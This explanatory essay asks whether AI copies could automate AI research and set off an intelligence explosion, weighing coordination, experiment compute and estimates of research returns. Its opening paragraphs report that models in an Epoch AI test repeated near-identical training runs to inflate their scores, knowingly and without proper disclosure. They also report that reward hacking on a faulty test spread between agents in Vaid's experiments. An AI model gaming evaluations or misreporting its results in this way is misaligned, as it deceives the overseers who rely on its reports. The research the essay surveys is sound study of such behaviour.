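A test of original AI research exposed another shared weakness. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would improve their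 scores. Their written reasoning showed that they knew this would mislead, but neither reported it properly. If a hundred copies behaved this way, people would have to check a hundred reports.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether each submission had been accepted. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

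Rejecting the cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each could see the code of six neighbors and one agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. But on a second problem, every agent in these networks followed the rule.

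Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of them used the same kind of programming problem, so they don't show how often this happens in real research teams. But they do show that a shared record, which agents need so they don't repeat each other's work, can also spread one agent's mistake to all the others.

### Which limits can give way

Training can reduce the shared weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Organization also helps. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. A developer could also combine different models, or train copies to approach problems differently. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones, because neural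 networks are much easier to change than brains.

AI researchers should also come to repeat less of each other's work and spend less effort coordinating. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) says that many systems of cooperating agents relied on elaborate written instructions, and predicts that developers will instead train agents to cooperate. Trammell thinks replacing human researchers with AI could also bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, because new copies need so little preparation.

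An experiment that depends on the result of an earlier one has to wait for it, however well the researchers work together. Faster chips can shorten each step, and a good simulation can sometimes replace a slow test, but someone has to develop these first. Researchers also can't avoid the wait by trying every possibility at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion parameters, at one bit each, would take a structure far wider than the distance light could travel in the age of the universe.

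In Trammell's model, current tools limit how many researchers can be useful, and better tools raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of research labor, the feedback works as the standard equation predicts. If the limit rises more slowly than the labor supply but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up research but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

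Nobody knows which of these is right, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. The results would show when extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change when that happens.

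## The computing power that experiments need

If a thousand copies each have a different idea for training better models, researchers can rarely tell which ideas work just by thinking. They train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. Training takes chips, and copying a researcher doesn't produce any. The sixth premise of the argument from copying is that nothing else research needs will hold the copies back. That premise is most doubtful for experiment compute, the computing power developers use to test ideas.

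Experiments already use most of the chips that developers set aside for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models.

### From a small test to a large one

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new way to connect the layers of a language model. A small first test might use a model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens of text. At 6 operations per parameter for each token, training the model takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 50 minutes on one H100 chip. The researcher also trains a standard model of the same size on the same text, then checks which model better predicts text that neither was trained on.

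If the change helps, the next test might use a model ten times as large and ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times as many operations. With a 100-billion-parameter model, a test takes a million times as many operations as the first one, or about five weeks on 1,000 chips. Researchers therefore test at a few smaller sizes, draw a trend line and predict how the change would work in a larger model they haven't trained.

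The prediction can be wrong because some changes help large models much more than small ones. For example, one change might save 10% of the training operations at every size, while another saves nothing in the smallest model but half the operations in a model a hundred times as large. A researcher who tested only the smallest model would keep the first change and discard the second, even though the second saves more in the larger model.

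This may have mattered a lot in the past. Tadepalli describes work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations and estimated how the differences would grow at the scale of leading models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and all other changes contributed a combined factor of 2.6. The most important change was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that most software progress might come from better data, but also that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from scaling up a few innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

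If so, software progress has depended on growing hardware in a way that the usual equations leave out. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed, raising A above T does not improve the model's ability. A reader commenting on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* concluded that software improvements without more hardware would be closer to a "damp squib" than an explosion.

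### A ceiling on research output

Economists often use the following formula for output that needs two inputs:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, all set to 1 today. The weight α sets the relative importance of compute and labor. The exponent ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is below one, compute and labor are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is above one, they are substitutes.

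When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and only the compute term is left. With K = 1 and α = 0.5, unlimited labor can therefore raise output to at most 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 that is 2⁵, or 32 times today's output. The table shows how much faster research goes with more labor and the same chips:

| σ | ρ | 100 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
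| 0.61 | −0.64 | 2.7 times | 2.9 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 0 | 10 times | 32 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 times | 270 times | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.61, a hundredfold larger workforce achieves most of the possible gain, and further copies add almost nothing. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, fitting three years of progress into one required an initial speed-up of about sixfold, which no number of copies could provide at this value of σ.

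The value 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. Tadepalli uses it to describe how well AI labor replaces human researchers across research tasks, and notes that this analysis leaves out experiment compute, so the value is only a rough guide here. The ceiling is also sensitive to α. Raising compute's weight from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to less than 8.

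Above σ = 1, output has no ceiling and eventually grows in proportion to labor. But the formula then implies that research is possible without experiments. At σ = 2, a developer with no experiment compute would still have research output equal to a quarter of its labor. Nobody expects that to be true, so a σ above 1 can only be a reasonable description over a limited range.

A ceiling on Y also weakens the feedback from copying. Once Y is close to its ceiling, extra copies hardly help, and ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress might by then be many times as fast as before, but it would slow down from there.

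### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They used 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the compute used for research and the price of renting that compute.

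The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. A company with σ = 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much compute per employee, so compute's share of its budget falls. A company with σ = 2.58 will use six times as much per employee, and its spending on compute will triple relative to wages.

The price of a computation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on compute. In the first version of their analysis, which measures compute in operations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

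The second version counts experiments close to the scale of the leading models. Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training to get the number of full-size training runs its research compute could support. Individual operations got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If researchers could easily have replaced these experiments, companies should have shifted their spending toward researchers, but they spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

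The same price history therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether an experiment means a fixed number of operations or a fixed fraction of a leading model. The conditions for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips also depend on σ. If σ is above one, the familiar condition applies, and r must be above one. If σ is exactly one, r times labor's weight in the formula must be above one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute a weight of about two thirds, leaving about one third for labor, so r would have to be above three. If σ is below one, growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, in which case human researchers would not have needed copies for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

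Neither estimate is strong. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different fraction wouldn't matter if it were constant. But the assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

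The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would make compute and labor complements rather than substitutes.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose better tests. A developer could randomly vary how much labor and experiment compute each team gets, using AI labor to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

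### The cost of 36 discoveries

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI looked instead at how much computing power past discoveries had taken. Barnett cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3, two of the best open models of 2024. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train all the models trained for the paper that introduced it.

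The totals vary widely between papers. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on a single machine with eight chips. The experiments on multi-token prediction, a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took almost 10,000 times as many. Davidson assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would be enough to repeat the Transformer experiments 750,000 times or the multi-token experiments 78 times.

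Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training across many chips, used a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett mainly wanted to know whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute, and he concluded that limits alone probably would not slow it dramatically. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half.

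This is good evidence that important ideas don't always need near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence that a developer could keep making progress with a fixed stock of chips. Barnett counted only published successes, so the count leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work that confirmed ideas in larger models. For example, eight chips were enough to discover the Transformer, but much of its value appeared only as developers trained much larger models.

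The computing power used to make a discovery has also been rising. Among innovations that took more than a negligible number of operations, the number per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, and the training compute assumed for GPT-4 would be enough for only 30 such projects. But part of the increase probably comes from researchers using more chips because they have more, and Barnett expects they would use chips more sparingly if they were scarce.

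### Whether better researchers need fewer chips

Critics at Epoch AI cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American factories, which implies a ceiling of about six times today's speed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that such studies usually look at cases where the amount of labor per machine varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labor by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to learn how to use plentiful labor well. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganize their work within weeks. These are good reasons to doubt that a low σ from manufacturing applies to AI research, but they don't show that σ is high there.

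A more direct reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They choose more promising ideas, design tests that answer more questions at once, and stop a training run as soon as it looks hopeless. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The formula leaves this effect out because it measures labor only by the number of workers.

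Such savings are limited. If researchers currently learn something useful from one experiment in ten, perfect choices could make research at most ten times as fast with the same number of equally large experiments. Copies also have to choose experiments well to save anything. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 wasted some of their chip time on nearly identical training runs.

Copies could also run smaller experiments. If results carry over from experiments that use a thousandth of the compute of a leading training run, a developer can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes this possibility, but a constant factor of a thousand doesn't change their conditions for an explosion. Research output rises sharply once, and then compute limits it again at a higher level. For growth to keep accelerating, the copies would have to keep getting better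 at predicting how large models behave from ever smaller ones. This is especially hard for changes that help only large models, although tests at several small sizes can sometimes show that a benefit grows with model size.

Davidson supports this reply with historical evidence. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that those chips could run fell significantly. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This counts heavily against a σ near zero for near-frontier experiments. However, both the research workforce and the total stock of chips were growing, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, larger training runs were producing much of the measured progress. We therefore can't tell from this history what would have happened with a fixed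 stock of chips.

Davidson also argues that experiments need less computing power as software improves. If researchers halve the operations needed both to run a model and to train one, the same chips can run twice as many copies and twice as many experiments. In the formula, doubling K and L together doubles Y, whatever the value of σ. The ceiling then rises with every improvement in software, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above one.

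For this to work, the compute needed for training has to fall about as fast as the compute needed for running models. Otherwise, whenever σ is below one, the slower decline limits the overall rate. The historical rates are fairly similar. According to estimates Tadepalli uses, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level fell about 2.7-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, and the compute to run one at a given level fell about 3.2-fold a year more recently.

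But those rates are for models of constant ability. A developer that uses every efficiency gain to train a better model, and then tests ideas on models nearly as good, can't run any more experiments than before. It could keep its best model at the same level for a while and use the computing power it saves for experiments, though it would then get more copies of about the same ability. Relying on efficiency gains also conflicts with the reply about smaller experiments, because better software has reduced the computing power needed for small experiments by less. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for models at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

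Finally, some improvements need few experiments of any size. Copies could write faster code for the chips, build better tools for agents or produce better training data. Davidson notes that only one of these routes has to work, and the nine innovations in Barnett's catalog that needed almost no computing power show that such opportunities exist. Some of these routes have limits, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as fast.

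Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case a compute shortage would not stop an explosion in its early stages. His main reason is that a low ceiling seems implausible, a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor rather than by measurement. He also considers the difference between the two ends of the range small until labor has grown more than a thousandfold, but a thousandfold increase already gives ten times today's speed if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0. Overall, he tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (raw compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

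### Dividing the chips

A developer can use the same chips to run copies of an AI researcher, test ideas, train its next model or serve customers. Running more copies therefore leaves fewer chips for the other uses, even if the copies are excellent at research.

Suppose σ is one and copies and experiments have equal weight. A developer then gets the most research by splitting its research chips evenly between the two. If it instead gives 90% of the chips to copies and 10% to experiments, it has 80% more copies but produces 40% less research, because the copies spend more of their time waiting for results.

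The best division of chips between copies and experiments can change as software improves. If copies become 100 times as efficient while experiments stay just as expensive, the developer should still divide its chips equally at σ = 1. At σ = 0.61, it should cut the copies' share from half to about 14%, which would give it 28 times as many copies instead of 100 times as many. At σ = 2, it should raise the copies' share to 99%.

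OpenAI has recently shifted more of its research compute to running AI copies. In July 2026 it reported that the share used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. This growth isn't enough to infer σ, because the models also became much more useful during those months.

Copies of an AI researcher could save far more computing power than they use if they find more efficient ways to run models. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling 9- to 40-fold a year, and copies could speed this up. If a developer uses 60% of its chips to serve customers, and copies running on another 10% find a way to do so with half the operations, the discovery frees 30% of all its chips. Some people still doubt that developers can spare many chips for AI researchers.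 A reader of Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a post in a newsletter about AI research, called that argument "somewhat wild" if the AI researchers are making very fast progress.

The developer can use those chips to run more copies or experiments, but with customer demand growing so fast, it can also sell the extra capacity and buy more chips with the revenue. A discovery that improves training doesn't benefit the copies until the developer has trained a new model, which also requires the same chips.

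## Estimates of whether the feedback sustains itself

The last premise of the argument from copying is that each round of research adds enough research labor to outweigh the growing difficulty of making discoveries. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and experiments don't hold it back, the premise holds when r is above one. Nobody has automated all AI research yet, so economists can't observe the full feedback loop. But r describes how software responds to research effort, so they can estimate r from past human research. To do so, they have to assume that a copy's work improves software in the same way as a person's.

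### One growth rate divided by another

Suppose software efficiency doubles every 8 months and cumulative research input doubles every 12. In two years, efficiency doubles three times and input doubles twice, so r is 1.5. As long as both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli calculated it this way for the leading AI developers in October 2026:

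r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

These are logarithmic growth rates, so 0.92 means that software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, and 0.86 means that research labor grows 2.4-fold.

The 0.86 comes from staff counts at OpenAI and other leading developers since late 2022. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the cost of running open language models that reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for better hardware, that cost fell 3.2-fold a year, a rate of 1.17.

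The other three estimates concern training, and each gets a sixth of the weight. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level fell 2.7-fold a year (0.99), and for image classifiers it fell 2.5-fold a year (0.92). The last estimate uses results from Gundlach and colleagues, but counts only the gains that don't depend on the size of the training run. Those gains total 2.6-fold over eleven years, a rate of 0.09.

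The result depends heavily on these choices. The cost of running models alone would give an r of 1.36, while the last estimate would give 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a leading model. With the same research input, those estimates could put r anywhere from 0.5 to 2.7.

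How to measure research input is just as debatable. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew only about 23% a year. If ideas from the whole sector improved the leading models, the denominator falls to 0.21 and r rises to 4.4. If experiment compute counts as research input alongside staff, the denominator rises to 1.15 and r falls to 0.8.

Tadepalli gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for r. If λ and η equal 1 in the research equation, an r of 1.07 means each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the one before. Each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the last if r were 0.45, and two thirds as long if r were 2.52.

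### The published estimates

Other researchers have used records from different fields. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs, which have unusually good data. Players have rated the programs for decades, so there is a measure of progress for each year, not just an average. Ho and Whitfill later studied computer vision and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research input.

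Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimate for Forethought starts from an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for r in image recognition. They also considered results from less closely related fields, including 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They then raised the estimate, judging that counting gains from better tools and fine-tuning as well as better training might double r, and that counting new abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. This gave a range of roughly 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

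| Estimate | Data on software progress | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
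| Forethought | Several fields, adjusted by judgment | None given | 1–4 |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, and others are partly guesses. Most include values both above and below one. The central values are fairly close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them rely on the same record of progress in computer vision.

All of these records also come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. If experiments matter as much as Ho and Whitfill suppose, and σ is one, r has to be above three for growth to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, and no central value in the table is that high.

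### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

The number of copies depends on how much compute it takes to run a model, but most of the estimates measure the compute needed to train one. Suppose researchers find a method that reaches the same ability with half the parameters and half the text. Training compute is proportional to parameters times text, so it falls to a quarter, while the compute needed to run the model falls only to a half. Training efficiency has doubled twice and running efficiency once. For the same research effort, r is therefore twice as high when calculated from training efficiency as when calculated from running efficiency.

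A method that only halves the text needed for training doesn't produce extra copies. The developer could use the saving to train a better model, but then someone has to decide how many ordinary copies one better copy is worth. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard equation works with training efficiency only if effective research labor rises in proportion to training compute, which nobody has shown to be true.

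Running costs can mislead in the other direction. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, such as by training a smaller model on much more text. Tadepalli cites an estimate that running costs fall about tenfold for every 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute. Part of the fall in running costs may therefore come from bigger training budgets, which a developer with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep increasing.

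In image recognition, running and training efficiency improved at similar rates. OpenAI found that running efficiency doubled every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and training efficiency every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Forethought compares training efficiency that doubles about every 8 months with running costs that halve every 3.6 months. With the same research input, the 3.6-month figure would make r more than twice as high. But running costs also fell because hardware got cheaper and sellers accepted lower profits, so Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of 6 months for both training and running efficiency.

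### When people still do part of the work

All these estimates of r concern whether progress would accelerate once AI does all the research. Tadepalli's model drops that assumption. It divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α. People do the rest, and can also help with the tasks that AI can do. AI progress then increases α and lets each chip get more done on the tasks that AI can already do.

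While AI can do only a limited share of the tasks, research capacity is:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is the number of human researchers, and X is the labor of the copies, measured in human researchers. σ describes how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it to 0.61. Once α reaches X/(L + X), people and copies are fully used, and R equals L + X.

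Suppose a developer has 100 human researchers and enough copies to do the work of 900 more. The formula gives these research capacities, again measured in human researchers:

| | Copies as efficient as now | Copies ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do half of the tasks | 420 | 540 |
| AI can do 90% of the tasks | 1,000 | 6,400 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, making the copies ten times as efficient raises capacity by less than 30%. The copies finish their half very quickly, but 100 people still have to do the other half. Even an unlimited number of copies would raise capacity only to about 590.

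If AI learns to do 90% of the tasks but gets no more efficient, capacity rises to 1,000 and stays there, because learning more tasks only spreads the same copies more thinly. If AI both learns more tasks and gets more efficient, capacity rises fifteenfold.

Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if two kinds of returns are both above one. The efficiency returns are the 1.07 from before. The capability returns are the number of times that the ceiling human-only tasks put on research, 590 in the example, doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

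Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli measures AI's share of them indirectly, with METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year, and 46% of that growth comes from software rather than additional training compute.

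To work out how much research a longer horizon lets AI take over, Tadepalli looked at how long people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks and estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

That estimate is less certain than its distance from one suggests. The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. None took longer than 18.5 hours, while real research projects can take months. The tasks also have a clear goal and a program that scores the result, which much research lacks. If the same method includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. The returns would fall by about as much if research tasks could not replace one another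 at all. With both changes, they would be only 0.5.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulated draws, varying each input over the range that published evidence supports. Both returns were above one in 49% of draws. Only the capability returns were above one in another 37%, and only the efficiency returns in 7%. The efficiency returns were the weaker of the two in 80% of draws.

The 49% is the share of draws that led to an intelligence explosion, not the probability of one. Tadepalli chose the ranges for the draws to cover conflicting estimates, and the data are noisy and describe past AI development. Adding another low estimate of efficiency progress to the average would lower the share even if nothing in the world had changed. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. An exact figure for efficiency progress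 would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than exact figures for all the other inputs combined.

The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Its only chips run AI copies, so a developer never has to wait for a training run or choose between more copies and more experiments. Including that limit would make an explosion less likely. On the other hand, the model would treat AI that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it may understate what very capable AI could do.

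### Naam's calibration

Naam (2026) gives a much more skeptical estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but he calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

He uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies three quantities:

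strength of the feedback = returns to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to software efficiency

Each response is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the product of the responses is above one. If copies did all the research and their labor grew in proportion to software efficiency, the last two responses would multiply to one, and the full product would equal r. The product is smaller while people still do much of the work. If r is about one, Naam's result means that a 1% gain in software efficiency currently raises research effort by only 0.1% to 0.2%.

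Cunningham and colleagues also find that the feedback is too weak, but by much less. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate the actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the feedback would have to be about 1.7 times as strong. Naam uses the same model and finds a gap at least three times as large, so the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

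Some of Naam's evidence for a weak loop comes from OpenAI. In his later essay on agent swarms, he recalls that its researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. This is good evidence that token use exaggerates the growth of research. It is weaker evidence about r, because the number of experiments depends on the supply of chips and doesn't show whether researchers chose better experiments.

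Cunningham and Whitfill, who built the model, don't put much weight on its numbers. In a July note for METR (2026), they called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In the later version of their paper, they add that the gain from each point on the index has recently been rising. Naam also calls his own figure tentative and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

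The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, was agnostic about it because it rests on many assumptions. He also questioned how much it matters whether an intelligence explosion happens, since he thinks AI is improving so quickly that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026), he doubted that AI safety discussions should revolve around the question.

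Even if Naam is right about today's loop, the argument from copying could still succeed. His calibration describes research in which people do much of the work, and the example of a developer with 100 human researchers shows how much stronger the loop could become as AI takes over more tasks. Naam answers that discoveries would keep getting harder even with fully autonomous AI researchers. That is true, but whether they would get harder too quickly for the feedback to sustain itself depends on r, which we can't infer from today's weak feedback.

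### What history can't show

Ho and Whitfill don't think historical data can settle the value of r, even though their estimate for language models is the highest central value in the table. Counting papers on language models leaves out work that began elsewhere. The Transformer, for instance, uses residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network and were developed largely for computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out universities, whose resources have probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

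Their results show how much this matters. With published papers as the research input, r for language models is 1.89. They also tried OpenAI's staff and compute instead, giving compute two thirds of the weight:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

The growth rates are 1.1 for training efficiency, 1.3 for OpenAI's spending on compute, and 0.85 for its staff. A different way of counting research on the same kind of model is enough to move r from well above the threshold to slightly below it.

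Progress is also hard to measure. For language models, the only estimate is an average rate of improvement over many years, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that the rate was constant. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, as it may have, dividing one average by another gives the wrong r.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI companies could fill some of the gaps by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. There are currently no public data on how much these companies spend running AI models for research.

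Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments. One would vary training data and algorithms separately to find out how much of software progress comes from better data. They think an explosion would be less likely if data explained most of the progress, though AI might also learn to produce better data. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they would also randomly vary how much computing power researchers get, which would help separate the effect of more chips from that of more researchers.

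They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. This would show how far copies could rely on small experiments, but only a few companies can afford the training run needed to test this at the scale of the leading models.

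## What AI developers' records show about AI research labor in 2026

Until someone runs such experiments, the best evidence comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have published measurements of their agents' research work, and Anthropic let METR examine some of its internal data. These records are fairly good evidence of how much AI labor the companies use, but much weaker evidence of how much that labor speeds up progress.

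### How much the agents work and what they cost

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, compares the running time of agents with the working time of people. Its unit is the agent-workday, which is eight hours of running time by one agent. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. That is about 25 hours, as if each researcher had one agent running around the clock. (OpenAI counts everyone in the organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.)

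Before June, the agents' total was below the human total, so the ratio roughly tripled in two or three months. OpenAI's compute takes about a year to triple, so much of the increase probably came from researchers handing over more work and from OpenAI using a larger share of its research chips to run agents. Both sources of growth will run out, because researchers have a limited amount of work to hand over and the agents' share of the chips can't exceed 100%.

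Running time is also a poor measure of work done, because an agent might spend an hour on something that would take a person ten minutes, or the reverse. OpenAI's spending figures give some idea of the labor's cost. By mid-August, the median researcher there used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

The average must then be at least $940 a day, because the top tenth adds $700 and the next four tenths add at least $240. That is roughly $300 or more for each of the 3.1 agent-workdays. So at customer prices, an agent's workday at OpenAI is not dramatically cheaper than a software engineer's, which costs $400 to $800, although the agent may get more done in it.

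OpenAI updated its measurements in the November installment of *Research acceleration* (2026). Drawing on that installment, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users now run up bills of up to $23,000 a day. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost $5.75 million over 250 working days.

According to Anthropic's figures from September, it had about 30,000 agents. How much labor they supply depends on how long each one runs. They would supply the working hours of about 126,000 full-time employees if they all ran nonstop, but only about 5,000 if each ran for an hour a day.

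### What the agents do with that time

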